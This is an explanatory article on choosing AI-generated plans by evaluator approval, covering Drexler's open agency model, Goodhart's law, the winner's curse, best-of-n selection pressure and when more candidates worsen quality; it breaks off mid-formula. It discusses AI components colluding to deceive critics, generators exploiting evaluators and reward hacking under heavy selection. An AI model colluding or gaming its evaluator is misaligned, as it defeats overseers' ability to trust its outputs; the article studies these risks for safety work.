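# Selecting AI-generated plans by evaluator approval: how it favours approval over quality, and what limits the effect

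## What is approval-filtered plan selection?

In approval-filtered plan selection, one part of an AI system proposes many plans and another part, a person or a model, decides which to carry out. Human institutions have long worked this way. For example, a city invites bids to build a bridge and a panel picks one. AI mainly increases the number of plans, since a language model can write hundreds in the time a consultant needs to write one.

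Approval filtering can make the whole system safer than the component that writes the plans, because a bad plan does no harm unless it is carried out. The weakness is that the evaluator can approve a plan for reasons other than its quality.

The generator is the component that produces candidate plans, and the evaluator is the person or model that scores them. A plan's approval score is the rating the evaluator gives it. Its true quality is how good it is by the standard the designers care about, whether or not the evaluator can recognise that quality.

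### From goal to chosen plan

A city transport office that wants fewer late buses writes that goal as a prompt, along with the budget and any limits. The generator might produce forty plans, which differ because generative models draw their outputs partly at random. The base distribution is the spread of plans the generator produces before anyone chooses among them. The evaluator gives each plan an approval score. The office keeps only the plan with the highest score and hands it to the people or AI systems that will carry it out. When results come in, the office can revise the plan or start again.

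Best-of-n selection means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Many deployment pipelines already work this way with a language model as the judge, according to *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests such judges on the work of AI research agents. Another common evaluator is a reward model, or preference model, which developers train on people's comparisons between outputs to predict which output people would prefer. Its score can differ from true quality because the model may mispredict people's judgement, and that judgement may itself be mistaken.

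Judges are less accurate at choosing among many candidates than tests on pairs suggest. In *Time to REFLECT*, judges were worse at finding the one verified piece of work among four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with a single alternative. Some of that drop comes simply from the number of candidates, because each added alternative is another chance for a flawed one to score too high.

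### Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* is the best-known proposal to build powerful AI around such a filter. It contrasts an open agency with the "unitary agent" of much AI safety writing, a single system that has its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans. An open agency separates these functions. A variety of generative models receive goals as prompts and propose a variety of plans. Independent critics help to compare the plans and select among them. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, while separate monitors report on progress. Drexler intends this for large undertakings, such as building a factory or developing a drug. In a follow-up, *Role architectures*, humans choose the plan, and AI systems supply evaluations and explanations.

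One reason to expect safety from this approach is that the plans are open to inspection. Somebody else has to execute a plan, so its author must state it in terms that other components can interpret and that people, with some caveats, can read. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He also writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis, that "Proposals can be discarded". Because the agency acts in increments, with limited stakes on any one proposal or evaluation, it can tolerate components that usually do roughly what people intend and occasionally make serious mistakes.

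The AI components could still conspire. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler argues that collusion gets harder as there are more participants, as their training, information and objectives vary more, and as designers limit communication between them. If a deception requires everyone to join in, one dissenting critic can be enough to expose it.

These answers address the worry about hidden intent well, but they do less about selection. Even if the generator and critics are honest and don't collude, the winning plan is still the one that scored best, and it may have done so partly because the evaluator misjudged it. A commenter on Drexler's post similarly objected that a system built from mostly well-behaved parts can still push towards bad results, for instance because every part gains from winning a larger budget. Another reader replied that deceptive outputs leave a record, and that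 people will stop using a model they catch deceiving them. The first commenter answered that the objection concerned the behaviour of the system as a whole, not individual agents lying.

Drexler concedes a similar point in *Role architectures*. He writes that people keep and spread the AI systems whose results appeal to them, and that selection for appeal can do harm. He adds in a footnote that domesticated species include tobacco as well as corn. He is describing which models survive over the years, but an office choosing among forty plans in an afternoon also selects for appeal. His advice to favour clearly explained proposals is sensible, but it rewards clarity, which a bad plan can also have.

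### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The approval score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured. Goodhart's law describes what happens to proxies when people rely on them. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the name covers.

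Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind. The score equals true quality plus noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for noise. If two bus timetables are equally good but the evaluator happens to underestimate the traffic on one route, the timetable that depends on that route is chosen. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches candidates so unusual that the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. For example, low cost may have gone with competent management in all the ordinary plans the evaluator learned from, but the cheapest of ten thousand candidates may be the one that leaves out maintenance. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It describes extremal failures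 as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure and the action breaks its link to the goal. Careful planners tend to write long sections on risk, so a long risk section is a sign of a good plan. If the office then tells the generator to include one in every plan, scores go up but the buses run no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to give credit for length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better.

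Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. For example, a bus contractor who has seen the scoring sheet can draft a plan that puts costs in areas the sheet doesn't cover. It is disputed whether a generator trained to win approval would learn to do the same.

Selection alone is enough to produce regressional and extremal Goodhart, whereas causal and adversarial Goodhart require someone to intervene. A designer who could guarantee that the generator was not trying to exploit the evaluator would therefore prevent adversarial Goodhart but still face the regressional and extremal kinds.

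### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

The regressional case has a longer history in the study of auctions. Several companies bid for an oil lease that is worth about the same to all of them, but none knows how much oil is there. Even if their estimates are right on average, the winner is likely to be the company that overestimated most. Three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield described this winner's curse in 1971 to explain why oil companies kept earning so little on offshore leases.

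*Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites figures from a review of the subject. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. That gap does not prove that the winners overpaid, but classroom experiments give clearer evidence. When students bid for a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made part of the profit that theory predicted.

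Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that a problem like the winner's curse in auctions also affects a single decision-maker with no rivals. Someone who estimates the value of several options, takes the estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. This is true even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors on each option average out to zero.

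A small invented example shows how. The transport office has five plans, and the evaluator scores them out of 100.

| Plan | True quality | Evaluator's error | Approval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bus lanes on the busiest streets | 70 | −4 | 66 |
| B: a new timetable | 64 | +12 | 76 |
| C: payment before boarding | 60 | −9 | 51 |
| D: priority at traffic lights | 55 | +6 | 61 |
| E: fewer stops | 51 | −5 | 46 |

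The errors add up to zero, so the plans average 60 in both score and true quality. The office picks plan B, which has the highest score, 76. Plan B's true quality is 64, which is 12 points below its score and 6 points below plan A's true quality. The filter still does some good, because plan B is 4 points better than a random pick would be on average, though its score implied a gain of 16.

Plan B's selection involved no deception. The generator made five straightforward attempts, and the evaluator was not predisposed towards any of them. Plan B won because the evaluator overrated it by a large margin, which no component had to intend.

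With other errors, plan A might have come first. But a plan is more likely to win when the error is in its favour, so over many such choices the winner's error tends to be positive. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) illustrates this with three options that are all truly worth zero, and estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The problem shrinks when the options differ in true value, because a clearly better option usually wins on merit. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the paper reports an expected disappointment of 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time; at two standard deviations the figures are 0.21 and 92%. A fault in Smith and Winkler's original simulation had put the disappointment at one standard deviation at only 0.22, so the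 problem shrinks less than their first paper suggested.

A filter that only approves or rejects has the same problem, even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example with AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that measure well. Suppose a change does harm of size *e*, and the measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of *e*. The change passes if it measures better than zero, which happens about one time in six. The measurement error averages zero overall but about 1.53*e* when the change passes, so a harmful change that passes looks, on average, like an improvement of about half of *e*.

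Experts make this mistake in their own work. Researchers studying data-driven decisions commonly fit a model to data, use it to find the best policy, and then use the same model to estimate how much the policy gains. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two relied on this method. In their tests, it reported gains of around 60% where the true effect was zero. Similarly, an approval score used to choose a plan is a poor forecast of how well that plan will do.

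Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and pulls noisier estimates harder. This can cure the disappointment but may not change the decision. If the evaluator is equally unreliable about all five bus plans, and the office had no prior reason to prefer one, every score moves towards the average by the same proportion and plan B still comes first. The remedy also requires a fair idea of how large the errors are, which the evaluator's record on ordinary plans does not provide in the extremal case.

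For any such filter, we need to find out how large the gap between approval score and true quality becomes as the generator offers more candidates, and whether the chosen plan actually gets worse or is merely overrated. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on picking the best treatment from randomised experiments, similarly distinguishes overestimating the winner from regretting the choice, and shows that the right correction depends on which of these the decision-maker cares about. In Smith and Winkler's example of three identical options, the overestimate is at its largest, but there is no loss from the choice because all three are equally good.

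Whether selecting for approval lowers quality depends heavily on how often the evaluator makes large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the score is quality plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If extreme errors are common enough to follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring candidates.

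## How much selection pressure does each extra candidate add?

The evaluator's mistakes matter more when selection is stronger, and the strength of selection depends mainly on the number of plans to choose from. A few short formulas describe this pressure for a single round with a fixed generator. They apply to approval scores, not true quality, and don't cover repeated rounds in which the generator learns from the evaluator.

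### Where the winning plan ranks

Evaluators use different scales, so it helps to replace each score with its quantile, the share of the base distribution that scores lower. A plan at quantile 0.9 outscores 90% of the plans the generator would produce. A single random plan is equally likely to fall at any quantile between 0 and 1.

Suppose the transport office uses best-of-n selection and draws its n plans independently. The winner falls below quantile u only if all n plans do, which has probability uⁿ because each plan does so with probability u. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, differentiate this to get the density of the winner's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. A random pick has a density of 1 everywhere. With forty plans, the winner's density is 40 at the top, about 0.66 at quantile 0.9 and practically zero at the median.

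Averaging u over this density gives the winner's mean quantile, n/(n+1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains this without calculus. If the generator writes n+1 plans, each is equally likely to score highest, so the last one beats the other n with probability 1/(n+1). The forty-first plan therefore has a 1 in 41 chance of replacing the current winner.

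Tied scores slightly lower the winner's mean quantile. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) used pools of 960 language-model responses per prompt, and rounding left only 6% to 40% of the scores in a pool distinct, on average. For n of 80 or more, the winner's mean quantile was still at most about 0.001 below n/(n+1).

### Selection measured in nats

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection has moved the output away from the base distribution. For each possible plan, there is a probability that the filter chooses it and a probability that the generator writes it in a single attempt. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the plans the filter chooses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

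OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this KL divergence to measure how much optimization has been done. In its simple example, someone samples until an output lands in a chosen subset, and the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. Taking the first plan in the top tenth therefore gives a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

For best-of-n, the ratio at quantile u is the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, whose logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log u. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. When n is large, this is almost one nat less than the log n that would come from taking only the top 1/n of the distribution, a similar form of selection.

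| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's mean quantile | Winners from the top 1% of scores | Average winning score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 | 4% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 | 15% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 47% | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.996 | 92% | 2.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.99998 | almost all | 4.27 |

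The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The sample size in the bottom row has been used in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted its curves to runs with up to 1,000 samples and then tested them with 60,000. The same paper warns against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization. Reinforcement learning, which trains the generator itself, uses far more KL for the same improvement in score, so the nats in the table are useful mainly for comparing one filter with another.

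Beirami and colleagues proved that the best-of-n formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The true value can be far lower when the generator has few distinct outputs. Their simplest example is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples are drawn, the filter can at most pick the better output every time, which doubles that output's probability. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

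The true KL divergence can also rise in steps. Another of their examples has five outputs, and the highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The divergence levels off near 1.4 nats once the filter reliably selects the second-best output. It rises again only as n approaches 10,000 and the best output starts to appear among the samples.

The formula is accurate when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score. Short factual answers break these conditions. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula gave too high a value even at around 20 samples. A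 transport plan several pages long will almost never repeat word for word, so the formula holds, but it counts two plans that differ by a comma as different outputs.

### Small gains in score, large changes at the top

Doubling the number of candidates adds a little under 0.7 nats of selection pressure. Going from 4 candidates to 5 adds 0.17 nats, and going from 64 to 65 adds only 0.015. The winning score also grows slowly. With normally distributed scores, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.51 and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. If the office's plans average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 40 plans should score about 82 and the best of 80 about 84.

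A common approximation for this growth is the square root of 2 log n. It is an upper bound, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* rates it as hopelessly inaccurate for small samples. It gives 2.15 for the best of 10, where the true value is 1.54, and 3.72 for the best of 1,000. Mroueh proves a closer limit, the square root of twice the KL divergence, which holds for any scores whose extremes are no more common than a normal distribution's. At n = 64 this limit is 2.52 standard deviations, while the actual gain for normal scores is 2.34. The gain can exceed the limit if the evaluator occasionally gives wildly high scores.

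The small average gains in these figures understate the effect of a large n, because it greatly changes which plans are likely to win. About half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores at n = 64, and nearly all do at n = 256.

Evaluators are rarely tested on the highest-scoring plans. If the office checks its evaluator on 500 typical plans, about five of them will come from the top 1% of scores. The evaluator could misjudge all five and still judge 99% of the sample correctly, but about half the winners of a best-of-64 filter come from that top 1%. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of reward-model benchmarks in *Whether or Where?*, because the benchmarks average over the whole range of scores. They also prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the number of candidates, n, reaches roughly 1/δ. Good results with 16 candidates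 are therefore weak evidence that the same filter will work well with 1,000. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise traces overoptimization mainly to inaccuracy among high-scoring outputs, which can go unnoticed while the KL divergence is small.

The chance of selecting a rare, top-scoring plan grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates, without the diminishing returns seen in the average winning score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can return only what the generator could have written. The chance of finding a rare exploit therefore depends on its probability and the number of draws. Suppose one plan in 10,000 contains an accounting trick that earns it the highest possible score. The winner of 64 plans has a 0.6% chance of containing the trick, and the winner of 128 has a 1.3% chance. Until the trick becomes common among winners,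 doubling the number of candidates roughly doubles the risk, even though it adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation to the average winning score.

The generator's highest-scoring outputs also matter more as n grows. Wang and Ying compared an image generator with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, using difficult prompts and the same score to pick the best images and report the results. The trained version had the higher average for single images, 0.219 against 0.180. With the best of 128 images per prompt, the original scored higher, 0.685 against 0.647, because training had improved typical images but made the rare excellent ones worse. An office that chooses its generator by the average plan may therefore not get the best one for a large n.

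### Approval by threshold

Many filters approve any plan that scores above a threshold instead of ranking plans. A planning committee may approve anything that scores 80 or more, or send drafts back until one passes. If a fraction p of the generator's plans would pass, the approved plan is a random draw from the top fraction p of the base distribution. Its mean quantile is 1 − p/2, the midpoint of that range, and the KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/p).

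If each plan passes with probability p, an office that retries until one passes needs 1/p attempts on average. This applies more selection pressure than best-of-n for the same average number of plans. With a pass rate of 1 in 64, the office writes 64 plans on average, and the approved plan has a mean quantile of 0.992, compared with 0.985 for best-of-64. The KL divergence is 4.16 nats instead of 3.17, and 64% of approved plans come from the top 1% of scores. Jacobson and colleagues calculate that the best rule of this kind matches the mean quantile of best-of-n with about half as many samples. Needing fewer samples is a reason to use such a rule, and they describe four recent methods that keep sampling until some measure of quality passes a threshold.

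Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n does better than retrying at equal KL divergence. At 3.17 nats, a retrying office would accept the top 4.2% of plans, with a mean quantile of 0.979. Best-of-n therefore reaches a given score while staying closer to what the generator normally writes, although retrying gets higher scores from a given number of drafts.

When the system retries until a plan reaches the fixed bar of 80, harder problems put more selection pressure on the evaluator without anyone changing a setting, because fewer plans pass. If the pass rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the KL divergence triples from 2.3 to 6.9 nats. The committee may see only the plan that passed, but with a log of the attempts it could estimate the pressure. Beirami and colleagues give an unbiased estimate based on the number of tries. If the plan passes on attempt M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 +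 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1) nats, which is zero for approval on the first attempt and about 4.25 for approval on the fortieth.

If the office instead draws a fixed number of plans and keeps every one above the bar, extra candidates don't make any approved plan more extreme. With a pass rate of 1 in 10, forty plans yield about four approvals and eighty yield about eight, all from the same top tenth. The number of mistaken approvals also doubles, which matters if the office carries out everything it approves. The pressure on each plan rises only if the office raises the bar in response to the extra candidates, as it must if it can carry out only four plans.

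### Near-identical candidates

All these figures are for independent draws, but forty plans may contain far fewer than forty distinct ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) had a language model write 4,000 research ideas on each topic, and only about 200 remained after removing those whose text was too similar to an earlier one. If duplicates always received the same score and the 200 ideas were equally common, the best of 4,000 would almost certainly be the best of the 200. Selection would make that idea about 200 times as likely as in a single draw. The KL divergence would therefore be log 200, or 5.3 nats, compared with 7.3 from the best-of-n formula.

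Newer work suggests the problem persists. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found AI-generated ideas less varied than human ones in all five datasets, though some of these used models as old as GPT-3. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), humans and models worked from the same background literature, and the models' ideas covered a much narrower range than the humans' ideas.

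Correlation between candidates reduces their effective number less when the filter picks the highest score than when it averages the scores. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the standard formula for averages, in which n samples with correlation ρ are worth n/[1+(n−1)ρ] independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. With 64 samples and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Suppose instead that the filter picks the best of 64 plans that all build on one outline, which accounts for half the variance in their normally distributed scores. The outline raises or lowers all the scores together, so selection can act only on the other half of the variance. The average winning score then falls from 2.34 standard deviations above the mean to 1.66, roughly what 13 independent plans would give.

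The same paper measures the effective number of distinct answers as one divided by the sum of their squared probabilities. If 70% of the office's plans propose a new timetable, 20% propose bus lanes and 10% change the fares, the result is about 1.9. This measure suits voting, where the most common answer wins. For best-of-n, it understates the range of plans that can win, because forty draws have a 98% chance of including at least one fare plan, and a single fare plan wins if the evaluator rates it highest.

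Duplicates can also do harm. Thirty versions of the same timetable have nearly the same true quality, but an evaluator that reacts to wording will score them differently, so picking the highest-scoring one selects almost entirely for the evaluator's error. *When More Sampling Hurts* recommends varied prompts and a mixture of models over more samples from the same source. This gives the evaluator real alternatives and also raises the effective n, so the winner comes from higher in the range of scores.

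## When does more selection stop improving the chosen plan?

As the number of candidates grows, the evaluator usually overrates the winner by more, whether the winners are getting better or worse. A plan can fall far short of its score and still be the best the office has ever had, so the office can't tell from its disappointment whether more selection is improving the chosen plan or making it worse.

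*Estimating the contributions of systematic and selection biases* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) presents models that divide this disappointment into a part due to selection and a part due to systematic bias, such as general optimism. An evaluator that adds ten points to every plan's score causes ten points of disappointment but still picks the same plan, because errors affect the choice only if they change the order of the plans.

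### Overrated but still better

Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution across the generator's plans, and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of a plan's lead over the mean score comes from quality and half from error. The highest-scoring of 100 plans scores on average 2.51 standard deviations, or 3.55, above the mean, but its quality is only 1.77 above the mean.

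| Candidates | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average | Amount of overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 candidates more than doubles the overrating, but it also more than doubles the gain in true quality. With a worse evaluator, each added candidate improves the chosen plan by less, but more candidates still help. If the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 2, the highest-scoring of 100 plans scores 5.61 above average and is truly 1.12 better than average, compared with 0.69 better for the highest-scoring of 10.

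Noise alone is therefore not enough to make the winner worse. Whether the winner gets worse depends on how common very large errors are, and on whether bad plans get larger errors than good ones.

### Quality along the ranking

Gui and colleagues reduce the question to a single curve. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of plans at score quantile u. The winner's quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the winner's expected true quality is

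V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

A larger n puts more weight on the top of the curve, and in the limit only the highest scores count. If Q never falls as scores rise, V never falls as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove that V changes direction no more often than Q does. Best-of-n can therefore start to do harm only if plans with higher scores are worse on average somewhere in the ranking.

A small fault in an evaluator's highest scores can be enough to make further selection harmful. For example, an evaluator might rank plans perfectly, except that the top 1% of its scores all go to worthless plans. If every other plan has a quality equal to its quantile, the expected quality of the highest-scoring of n plans is V(n) = 0.99ⁿ⁺¹·n/(n+1). This is 0.49 for a single random plan, 0.81 for 10 plans, 0.48 for 70 and 0.05 for 300.

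The formula for one more candidate shows where such a fault takes effect. The new plan matters only if it beats the current winner. With n plans already drawn, the probability that the current winner lies below quantile u and the new plan above it is uⁿ(1−u), which is greatest at u = n/(n+1). Whether a 65th plan improves the choice therefore depends mainly on whether the evaluator is right around the 98.5th percentile.

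These results depend only on the order of the scores, so shrinking every score by the same proportion would not move the turning point. They assume that the candidates are independent and the evaluator doesn't change, but they assume nothing about the kind of mistake it makes, so they apply to plans as well as to short answers. A transport office would find it hardest to learn Q near the top, since it rarely finds out how all of its highest-scoring plans would have turned out.

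### How the size of rare errors matters

Gui and colleagues next assume that the score is quality plus an independent error, and that quality has a minimum and a maximum. A very high score can then come from a good plan or a large error. A good plan needs a smaller error than a bad one to reach the same score, so how strongly a very high score indicates a good plan depends on how much more common the smaller error is.

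The table uses their formula to show the chance that a plan with a given score is good, in a simple case where half of all plans are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0). It covers three error distributions, each with a scale of one. The tails of a Laplace distribution shrink by the same factor with each additional unit of distance from the centre. The Student-t distribution, here with three degrees of freedom, has the power-law tails of heavy-tailed error.

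| Approval score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

We would expect normally distributed errors from an evaluator that makes many small, unrelated misjudgements, such as being slightly too optimistic about fares or slightly too pessimistic about roadworks. Very large errors almost never occur, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good plan. With more candidates, the winner's quality keeps rising towards the maximum, but slowly. When quality varies continuously, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 removes only about 30% of the remaining shortfall.

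Laplace errors could come from an evaluator that accepts a plan's unsupported claims one after another, with the same chance of becoming suspicious at each. With such errors, a score of 10 is no better evidence of a good plan than a score of 1. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the winner is a good plan rises to 73% in this example and then stays there.

Heavy-tailed errors have no practical size limit. For example, an evaluator might miss a misplaced decimal point in a passenger forecast. The slip makes a bad plan look as strong as a good one, so the highest scores go to plans with slips in them. The winner's expected quality then falls back to that of the average plan, though no lower in this model, and the office loses everything it gained by choosing.

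The chosen plan's quality can start to fall after only a few candidates. In the half-good, half-bad case, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number of candidates is 5 for Student-t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22–24 with five. Tripling the size of all the errors hardly changes these numbers. In their simulations with continuous quality, a more accurate evaluator delayed and reduced the decline. With very heavy tails and a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, the chosen plan's quality peaked at 12 candidates and had fallen by half a standard deviation by 512. With a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at 32 candidates and fell by 0.30 standard deviations.

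An evaluator's errors can be heavy-tailed even if nearly all of them come from a light-tailed distribution. Errors of unlimited size on one plan in 10,000 hardly affect selection from 100 candidates, but with enough candidates, the plans with these errors fill the top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues conclude that no trial with a limited number of candidates can rule out a decline in quality beyond that number. In their simulations, Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced no decline up to 512 candidates, although in theory one must eventually occur.

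People mostly judge plans on a fixed scale, which limits the size of scoring errors, but a plan that earns full marks because of a misplaced decimal point still ranks at the top. Suppose 2% of plans get full marks and ties are broken at random. After a few hundred candidates, the winner is a random plan from that 2%, and adding more candidates makes no difference. Whether selection helped depends on how many of those plans are good.

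The assumption that quality has a maximum suits a bus timetable, since there are only so many late buses to prevent. It is less suited to drug development, where a few projects are worth far more than the rest. There, exceptionally high approval can reflect exceptional quality as well as a large error by the evaluator. When Gui and colleagues replaced bounded quality with normally distributed quality, the number of simulated settings with a clear decline fell from 24 to 17 out of 54.

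### When bad plans get the largest errors

For plans, the least believable assumption so far is that an evaluator's errors don't depend on a plan's quality. Sound bus plans tend to use familiar measures that an evaluator can check, so they get similar scores. A bad plan may rest on an untested traffic model, so some evaluators will reject the plan and others will find it brilliant.

Gui and colleagues prove that the result for normal errors can reverse when the spread of the errors varies with plan quality. As n grows, the quality of the plan chosen by best-of-n tends towards whichever level has the widest spread, because at extreme scores a wider spread outweighs any fixed advantage that better plans have. If the worst plans have the widest spread, best-of-n ends up choosing them, which is worse than choosing at random.

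Ordinary accuracy tests can fail to show that more selection will make the chosen plan worse. In one simulated case, the evaluator ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet the chosen plan's quality peaked at 32 candidates and had fallen by 0.60 standard deviations by 512. With a less accurate evaluator, quality peaked at 4 candidates and fell by 1.94 standard deviations, to well below that of the average plan.

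Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the same contest for answers that are either right or wrong. If both groups have normally distributed scores, and the wrong answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, selection helps at first and hurts later. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

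n* = exp[(difference in means)² / 2(difference in standard deviations)²].

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, then n*, a rough estimate of the best number of candidates, is about 7. If it is 1.25, n* is about 3,000, so a modest difference in spread can matter a great deal. Real plans are seldom simply right or wrong, but an office could similarly separate plans that would reduce delays from those that wouldn't.

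Heavy tails can also arise when the error depends on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the error has a light, exponential tail at any one level of quality, but is typically larger when quality is lower. Across all levels, the errors follow a power law. The average quality in this model is 1, but it is only 0.02 among outputs that the measure overrates by 100, and pushing the score as high as possible drives quality to its minimum.

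Dependence isn't always harmful, however. An evaluator might see a plan's savings but not its later repair costs. If repair costs are unrelated to savings, plans with higher scores are still better on average. Selection becomes harmful where an extra euro of visible savings comes with more than a euro of hidden repairs. For example, the first cuts to a maintenance budget may remove only waste, while the last ones cause breakdowns. Q then rises with the score for most plans but falls among the highest-scoring ones.

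### One turning point or several

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that true quality has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. This leaves four regimes, shown here with invented examples of evaluators that could produce them.

| Regime | Adding a few candidates | Adding very many | Possible evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
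| Monotonic improvement | helps | helps | makes small errors, equally large for all plans |
| Reward hacking | helps | hurts | rejects careless work but falls for spectacular promises |
| Reward grokking | hurts | helps | prefers dull plans to good ones but recognises a masterpiece |
| Immediate decline | hurts | hurts | rewards plans for avoiding any change |

In their analysis, the regime depends on whether true quality rises or falls with the score at the two ends of the ranking. For answers that are either right or wrong, Yano and colleagues give a more direct test of the first step. Going from one candidate to two helps exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Good results on benchmarks that use such pairs predict only that this first step will help.

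Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, an evaluator might rank bad plans in the bottom half, good plans from there to the 90th percentile, bad plans again up to the 99.9th, and good plans in the top 0.1%. The chosen plan is then good 61% of the time with 3 candidates, 5% of the time with 45, and 63% of the time with 1,000, so the curve has both a peak and a trough. The theorem by Gui and colleagues guarantees the single turning point by requiring that Q itself change direction no more than once.

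When an office averages plan quality over different tasks, the average can peak more than once as the number of candidates grows, even if each task has a single peak. For example, selection might stop helping early for easy route changes and much later for redesigning a whole network. A fall in the average after 20 candidates therefore doesn't prove that every larger number is worse.

### What a small average error guarantees

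An office may know how large its evaluator's errors typically are without knowing how they are distributed. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a guarantee for this case. They assume that score and true quality both lie between 0 and a maximum R, and define the evaluator's error ε as the root-mean-square difference between the two over the base distribution.

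The guarantee also depends on coverage, which is how readily the generator writes plans as good as those the office hopes for. If the office would be content with a random plan from the truly best 1% of the generator's plans, this target distribution makes each of those plans 100 times as likely as the generator does, so the coverage coefficient C is 100. In general, C is the ratio of a plan's probability under the target to its probability under the generator, averaged over plans drawn from the target. If the generator never writes a good plan, C is infinite and no number of candidates is enough.

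Once n is large enough compared with C, the expected shortfall of the winner from the target is at most, up to constant factors,

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε·√n.

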